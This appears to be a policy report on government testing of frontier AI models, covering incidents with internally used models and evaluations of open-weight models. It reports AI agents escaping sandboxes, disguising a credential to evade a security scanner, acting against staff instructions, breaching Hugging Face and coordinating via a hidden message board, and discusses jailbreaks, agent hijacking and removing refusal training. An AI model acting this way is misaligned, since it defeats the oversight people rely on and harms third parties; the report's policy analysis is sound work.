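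But the argument for going first is strongest while few others have the model. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale the same day it released Mythos 5.1. Fable's filters limited what the public could do, but anyone who got past them would have had the same underlying model that AISI was waiting for. If American systems needed more time, delaying the public release would have protected them better than delaying the British test.

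Testing one after the other also takes longer than testing in parallel. If the American review takes the full 30 days that the June order allows and AISI needs 14, the two take 44 days in sequence but 30 in parallel. A developer with a fixed launch date is unlikely to wait the extra two weeks, so the second tester will probably get only the time the first leaves. If the developer allows 30 days in total and the American review takes 25, AISI has five of the 14 days it needs.

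A second tester is useful because testers miss different things. AISI got further towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 than the other outside testers Anthropic had engaged, and Amazon's researchers then found a bypass that led to the export order. If two testers each have a 50% chance of finding a weakness, and their chances are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. The gain is smaller if they use similar methods. A British test may also be the only government test that outsiders can read about, because the American centre no longer publishes its findings.

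Parallel testing would take more of a developer's staff time and would not remove the risk of leaks. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and giving AISI remote access, as METR had to Mythos 5.1. The two governments could also divide the work at first, with AISI testing the public version's safeguards while American agencies ran their classified cyber tests. AISI could then test the less restricted version once the most urgent repairs to American systems were under way.

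## Incidents and disclosures about models used only inside companies

The White House's request about AISI concerned which government should test a model first before its launch. By then the developer's staff have usually been using the model for weeks, and some models never launch. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving models that were being used only inside the companies. For most of these incidents, there is no public sign that a government tester had seen the model beforehand.

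### Why staff get a model before any tester

A company has to use a model to find out whether it is worth releasing, and it sets a launch date only once the results look good. The June executive order provides for government access in the 30 days before that date, so the government's work comes near the end of the process.

System cards rarely give the date when staff began using a model, but Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives it as 24 February 2026, 42 days before partners got the model on 7 April. If the June order had been in force and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after staff did. With a two-day window, officials would have received it 40 days after staff did.

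In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the model as still limited to internal use, so it had been used only internally for at least that long.

### Failures that appeared in staff use

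That OpenAI model could work alone for very long periods, and its behaviour is the clearest example of a risk that arose during internal deployment. In one case, staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They told it to post its results only to the company's chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, stopped them from doing this. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

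OpenAI quickly closed the submission its unreleased model had published, but other contestants had already used the method in their own entries. Publishing the method did no harm in this case, but OpenAI could not undo it.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. It openly described what it was doing. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each one looks acceptable. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

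OpenAI's account mentions no government tester. Government testing before staff used the model might not have helped much, because OpenAI's own pre-deployment tests missed these failures and a tester using similar short tasks would probably have missed them too. But a tester who waited for the public release could not have caught them before staff used the model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of the other incidents happened while companies were testing models, rather than during ordinary staff work. The best known is the July breach of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents ran on more than one OpenAI model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model the company had not yet released.

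The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and reached other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

Nolan relayed an account of a talk in which two OpenAI security researchers traced the incident back to early May. Agents struggling with their assigned tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity linked to the board, but the people on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

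US officials had seen a preview of GPT-5.6's capabilities in June, though it is unclear how much they tested. There is no public sign that a government tester had examined the stronger model. That model may have been GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was developing at the time and which AISI tested before its September launch. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes the breach and Astra's hacking ability as separate developments.

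An earlier government test would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. OpenAI already expected the models to be good at hacking, which is why it was testing them. The failures were in the isolation of the test environment and then in the decision to carry on after the alert. A government inspector who examined the environment might have caught the isolation problem, but the public terms of the American testing arrangements don't provide for such an inspection.

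### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. No public account indicates that a government tester had seen the research model.

OpenAI kept releasing products during the pause, launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and its always-on agents a week later. An official who watched only for new releases would have had no reason to think anything was wrong, even though OpenAI had stopped work on its strongest models.

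### Anthropic's test models

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The research model is the hardest to cover with pre-release testing, because Anthropic did not plan to release it (Defense One, 2026).

All three cases happened because an outside testing company misconfigured an environment, leaving internet access open. Nolan reported in August that Meta had a similar accident with Muse Spark 1.1.

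Anthropic later found a fourth case. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. CAISI tested Opus 4.6 before its February release, so the model counts as tested. But Anthropic discovered the break-in months after it happened, so it could not have warned CAISI during its testing.

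Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's "testing models" had sent 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems. The incident came to light in October, but public accounts don't name the model, so it is unclear whether it had been released or whether a government had tested it.

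In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. This was a different model from the one in the visa case, and it had been on general sale since 2025. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The incident shows that a small public model with live web access and a loose instruction can waste detectives' time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since narrowed the web access of models under test.

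The public evidence on whether a government tester had seen each model first is thin:

| Incident | Model | Government tester beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test, January | Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI tested the model before its February release; unclear whether it had it before the break-in |
| Access to real systems, disclosed in July | Anthropic research model with no planned release | No public sign |
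| Unauthorised actions in staff use, disclosed in July | OpenAI's long-running model | No public sign |
| Hugging Face breach, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Officials saw a preview; extent of testing unclear |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Unnamed pre-release OpenAI model | No public sign |
| Visa applications, May and August | Unnamed Anthropic test model | No public sign |
| Internet access that led to the September pause | Unnamed OpenAI research model | No public sign |

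The lack of any public sign that a government tested these models is only weak evidence that none did, because CAISSI stopped publishing its findings in 2026 and the NSA's tests are classified. It is also possible that no government tested them, since none of the arrangements requires a developer to show a model to a government before staff use it.

The incidents also temporarily reduced outside testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused external cyber tests of its pre-release models after the July disclosures. Anthropic resumed them under new rules, including isolated test environments and live monitoring. The pause may have affected government testers as well as private ones.

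### The directive of 9 October

The White House responded to the visa applications with its first reporting demand to all AI companies. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

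The statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, does not define an incident. The visa applications clearly qualify, but it is much less clear whether a company must report an escape attempt that its sandbox blocked, or a model that ignored an instruction and did no damage. Reports of these near misses might be the most useful to a government because they would come before any harm, but there would also be far more of them.

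It is also unclear whether "immediately" is counted from the event or from its discovery. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. That is slow counted from discovery, and very slow counted from the first application in May. But a company could not meet a deadline counted from the event if it found the incident only by searching old transcripts, as Anthropic did.

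The task force's statement names no penalty, no way to enforce it and no law that lets the task force demand reports. It refers to the administration's voluntary memorandum with the leading developers, but the directive is supposed to apply also to companies that never signed the memorandum. When the task force issued the statement, it had not yet built a system for receiving reports. Stan wrote a week later that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build one to provide early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

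Companies may comply anyway. Anthropic published its own report on the incidents the same day, and a company that has seen the government force a model off the market has good reason to avoid another dispute. But reporting an incident doesn't oblige a company to hand the model over for testing.

### What reaches governments without an incident

Governments test some models before release. NIST said in May that CAISI had evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. It did not name the models or say whether their developers' staff were already using them, so outsiders cannot tell to what extent these tests cover models used only inside companies.

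California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The developer's published safety framework must also explain how it manages those risks, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet this law and the corresponding European rules.

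SB 53 is the only measure discussed here that legally requires a developer to tell an American government about the risks of its internal use. But that government receives only a summary of the company's own assessment and does not get the model. The law also exempts these summaries from public records requests, so outside researchers can't check them.

A model could go from first staff use to launch between two reports. If a company reports every 91 days and uses a model internally for 42 days before release, as with Mythos Preview, there is about a 46% chance that a report falls due during those 42 days.

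SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The visa applications probably would not have counted, and the Hugging Face breach may not have either. The October directive is vaguer than California's rule but could cover much more.

### Company reviews and embedded evaluators

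Since at least April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest risk level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached this level for hacking.

The November document added a review before a model moves from research into staff use, and another before release. For staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Research models now train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

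OpenAI reviews a model before staff use it, which is the right time, and no government test is required at that point. But OpenAI designs and runs the review itself and decides whether the model has passed. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results.) A government could inspect such documents even if it lacked the staff to test every checkpoint, though OpenAI says it is still building towards the most rigorous version.

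Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from the evaluation nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

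Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Both have daily access, but a bank examiner works for the state and can call on its legal powers, whereas METR's staff work for a nonprofit and are there because Anthropic agreed to it. The four groups at OpenAI are not state testers either.

Embedded evaluators may still learn more about internal deployment than any government tester now does. They can see how staff use a model over months, the kind of use in which OpenAI's long-running model failed. Whether officials benefit depends largely on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

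### Whether a staff-only model needs a state test

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, set out the concern about internal deployment before any of these incidents. It argued that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that build them and could stay there, out of public view. A company might use such a system to automate its own research, so that each model helped build a stronger one. The paper warned that people could lose control of this process, or that one company could gain enormous power without the rest of society noticing. It proposed extending companies' safety frameworks to internal use and sharing selected information with governments.

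There is a reasonable case against government testing of models that only a company's staff can use. Such a model has few users, mostly experts, and the company can monitor those users and switch the model off. Most people who might misuse it have no access. Checkpoints also change quickly, so a government might take two weeks to test a version that the company has already replaced. CAISI is small, and testing models that are never released would leave it less time for ones that millions of people are about to use.

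This argument assumes that the model stays inside the company, but someone who stole the weights could run it without the company's monitoring. In April, Anthropic's security team judged that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Officials could use a state test to learn how much damage a stolen copy might do, and therefore how much protection the model needs, though the test would not prevent theft. Remote access would let them run the test without making another copy of the weights.

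Accidents are a more immediate problem, since they have already happened. Hugging Face was not a user of OpenAI's unreleased model, and the State Department had not asked Anthropic to test anything on its website, so having few users doesn't limit how many people a model can affect. Many of these accidents happened during tests, including one run by AISI itself, so they are not a simple argument for more testing. Checking that a company's test environments are properly sealed would address them more directly than measuring again how well the model can hack.

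AI-led research is the concern with the least public evidence and possibly the largest stakes. If an untested model writes the training code or designs the experiments for its successor, a flaw in the first model could affect the second before a government has seen either. None of the incidents in the table involved AI-led research, and officials know little about how much of this research models already do. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that an October proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would at least help a government decide which internal models to ask for.

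A practical rule would be to test a model when a company first gives it to staff widely or lets it do substantial research, provided it is clearly more capable than the last model a government examined. Testing every checkpoint would waste a small office's time. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations". If "deployment" includes the internal deployment that OpenAI now reviews itself, these institutions would test models before staff use them.

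Anthropic may already have created a convenient time for a government test. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026) reports that the wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A government tester could use those two weeks without further delaying the company's research, but Anthropic has not publicly committed to share the model with one during the wait.

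## Government tests of open-weight models after release

OpenAI could pause its long-running internal model because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A company that keeps a model's weights private can also watch for misuse, ban users, repair its filters or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls once other people have copies, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days would have had little effect on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

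Downloaded models also lose their safeguards easily. Someone with the weights can retrain a model not to refuse requests, or get the same result by editing the model directly, a method called abliteration. The developer can't prevent either and probably won't find out.

If a government finds a serious flaw in a closed model a week after launch, the developer can still add a filter. With an open-weight model, the government can only warn people, because the developer can't change copies that have already been downloaded. But governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. The US Commerce Department can download a public model even if the Chinese company that made it would never sign an agreement with it.

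### The American reports on Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI has published at least six reports on open-weight models since September 2025, one of them jointly with AISI.

| Model | Launch | Report | Days from launch to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 125 |
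| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 (4 days before the weights were due) |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | 17 Sep 2026 | 34 (about 20 days after the weights) |

The first report covered three models from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

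The difference in security was much larger. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, which means many people had chosen them without this information.

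Kimi K2 Thinking came from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the earlier DeepSeek models. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench set, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. CAISI called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The report refers readers to the DeepSeek evaluation for its methods, so CAISI probably tested Kimi in much the same way.

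For the 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI ran the published weights on cloud servers under its own control. It did not use the companies' own services, whose results might differ. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
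|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | Not run | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
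| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI awards points for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

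GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks as an agent in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. It resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. A serious attacker would probably remove that training first, and CAISI noted that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

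### Models tested before their weights came out

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their joint test results on 23 July. The test counts as after release because users could already use the model, but it came before anyone could download the weights.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 early, which limited their work. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not reach the last stage, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached that stage in an average of 20 tasks.

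The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so a real company with decent security would be harder to break into.

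Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In a Reuters story, Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

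Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. It could enforce that restriction on its own service, but hardly on other people's computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model over two weeks, after which the company published the weights under a permissive licence.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if buyers distrust open weights. But the result is not surprising, because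 CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks.

In October, two months after the model became downloadable, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body separate from Britain's AISI, published an evaluation on 30 October, 77 days after the launch. It rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

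A government could have finished some of this work before the weights came out. Z.ai waited two weeks to release them. CAISI took a week to report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI and AISI together took a week to report on Kimi K3. There is no public sign that Z.ai offered either institute early access or that either asked for it.

### What a late test is still good for

A government report can correct a developer's claims. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones, put it about eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote.

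Before CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, the public had mainly Z.ai's account and some private tests. Nine days after the launch, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model's agentic abilities rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three weeks later, CAISI published figures showing that the model was well behind both at building attacks.

Honest users can act on a late report. A company that learns its customer service agent is easy to hijack can switch to another model, and a government department can decide not to buy one. Software companies can learn which kinds of attack to prepare for. A poor safety score does not deter people who want to misuse a model, and they might use the report to pick the most capable one.

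That usefulness depends on the results being published. In December 2026, the latest model assessment on NIST's list of the American centre's publications was of GLM-5.3, although the centre was still issuing general guidance. This fits reports that the centre has stopped publishing its findings on models. The list may be incomplete, but there is no sign of a newer open-weight evaluation, so outsiders now depend more on AISI, Japan's institute and private testers.

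### gpt-oss and other American open-weight models

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. There is no public sign that CAISI or AISI tested them beforehand, although OpenAI had arrangements with the US and UK governments.

To test what an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI trained the larger of the two models to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, which it called malicious fine-tuning. The altered model still did not reach the company's "High" danger threshold, and it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. This test was in one respect tougher than CAISI's later evaluation of GLM-5.2, because OpenAI examined an altered model as well as the one it meant to publish. But OpenAI chose the threshold and ran the test, and outside experts only reviewed it.

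CAISI tested gpt-oss after its release, as one of the American models it compared with DeepSeek's. It published that report 56 days after gpt-oss came out. CAISI has not published a separate report on gpt-oss, though it has done so for some far less popular Chinese models. One of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month on Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its first month. An evaluator worried mainly about how many people could misuse a model would have started with gpt-oss. But CAISI had instructions to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates".

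Less is known about government testing of other American developers' models. Meta named no government tester in its launch documents for Llama 4, and that model's successor, Muse Spark, is closed. Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron 3 without announcing any agreement with CAISI, and Reflection AI has not announced one either. CAISI's confidential evaluations may have included some American open-weight models, but no developer or official seems to have said so.

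The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that, as Nolan pointed out, worry Washington most. Officials could never have expected Chinese companies to submit those models, but could have asked Nvidia or OpenAI for theirs before release. These are the open-weight developers that an American voluntary scheme has the best chance of reaching.

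### How many months open models trail

To measure the lag, researchers usually take a new open-weight model, find the closed model that first reached the same score, and count the months between the two releases. The answer depends heavily on the test, even for a single model:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
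| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined cyber score | Not reported | About 4 months |
| CAISI's combined overall score | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

The figures in the top row come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also shows that the lag has been unstable. Measured the same way, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

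CAISI's combined scores use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI then rescales ability so that each extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

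DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, but it gives each model only one score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that doesn't reflect its ability in either.

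AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks and a longer simulated attack. The short tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones for experts, and models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On the simulated attack, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives the short tasks more weight because there are many more of them. The lag of four to seven months in 2026 is clearly shorter than the six to ten months AISI found in unpublished tests from January to September 2025.

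CAISI, like AISI, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Their agreement is reassuring because CAISI's political superiors wanted to show that American models were ahead, while AISI had no such assignment.

Measures of general capability from outside government mostly put open-weight models' lag at about four months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own capabilities index, up from three in an earlier estimate. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a Mozilla report that gave the same figure.

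*How far behind are open models?* explains some of the disagreement. It combined 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and open-weight developers may depend more on good public scores to attract users. If so, the private figure is closer to the lag on problems the models have never seen.

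The best recent estimate for hacking from a government tester is four to seven months. It predates GLM-5.3, which within two months more than doubled its predecessor's ability to write attack code.

### Whether testing closed models gives advance warning

Someone could cite this lag to defend government testing that concentrates on closed models. The best models have consistently been closed, and open ones reach the same level some months later. A government that tests today's closed models therefore learns roughly what the models anyone can download will be able to do months from now. AISI makes part of this argument when it describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws.

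The history of Claude Mythos Preview supports the argument fairly well. AISI tested the model before Anthropic gave it to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Around 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues compared it with Mythos Preview because both could build complete attacks by themselves. Defenders therefore had about 143 days' notice. They may still have some time before an open model fully matches Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.3 was behind the leading models in Irregular's results.

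Government testing before release accounts for only a small part of that notice. Most of it came from Anthropic's announcement and from the months Z.ai needed to catch up. An agency that got a closed model 30 days before its release would gain one month of notice on top of a lag of four to seven months. It could gain more by testing earlier. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, so a test on that date would have given about 185 days' notice of GLM-5.3.

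Finding a flaw is usually quicker than getting every hospital and small business to install the fix, and the fix can itself help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If closed models help defenders find thousands of flaws, the defenders will publish thousands of fixes, and an attacker with an open model can study each one before everybody has installed it.

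Averages also make the remaining time look longer than it is. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models on "The Last Ones", yet it completed the attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of that rate, and a real target might notice the first failure. But repeated attempts are cheap, as AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 cost $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

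The warning is least reliable outside hacking. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored less than two points below Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, but well under half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Knowing a lot of science doesn't necessarily mean a model can help with a biological weapon, and strong models may all score too near the maximum on the easier science tests for those tests to distinguish them. Still, an official who assumed that open models were four months behind in every field could be badly wrong about biology. AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. An open-weight model trained mainly on biology might be released before any comparable closed model.

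Fable 5's safeguards don't carry over to GLM-5.3, so attacking them didn't show testers how readily GLM-5.3 will help an attacker. Tests of closed models are useful for predicting open ones when the safeguards are switched off, because that is close to how an attacker would run a downloaded model.

The warning also has to reach people other than the testers. AISI's April findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international alerts. American testers no longer publish their results, so a software company outside the group of trusted partners could miss most of the warning from their tests.

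The advance-warning argument justifies testing the leading closed models first, at least for hacking, but it is a weak reason not to test open models before their weights are released. The lag between closed and open models gives a range of several months for a whole class of models, whereas testers measured Kimi K3 directly within a week. If a developer offers a hosted version two weeks before publishing the weights, there is enough time for such a test, and the developer could still change its plans if the result was bad.

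## Developers outside the United States, and what their own governments check

Most of the open-weight models that CAISI and AISI tested late came from China. It is unclear whether any developer based outside the United States has ever given either body a model before release, since such a test could have been confidential. All five companies with announced American agreements are American, and the developers known to have given AISI early access (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or American-owned. In the closest documented case, the French developer Mistral let unnamed "state authorities" examine its newest model in October 2026, about three weeks before it published the weights.

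### The main foreign developers

The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI, now better known abroad as Z.ai. Of these, only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. Naver and Samsung from South Korea also signed, as did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. These four developers' models trailed the leading Chinese ones through 2025.

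Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the strongest European developer. Its Large 4 model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

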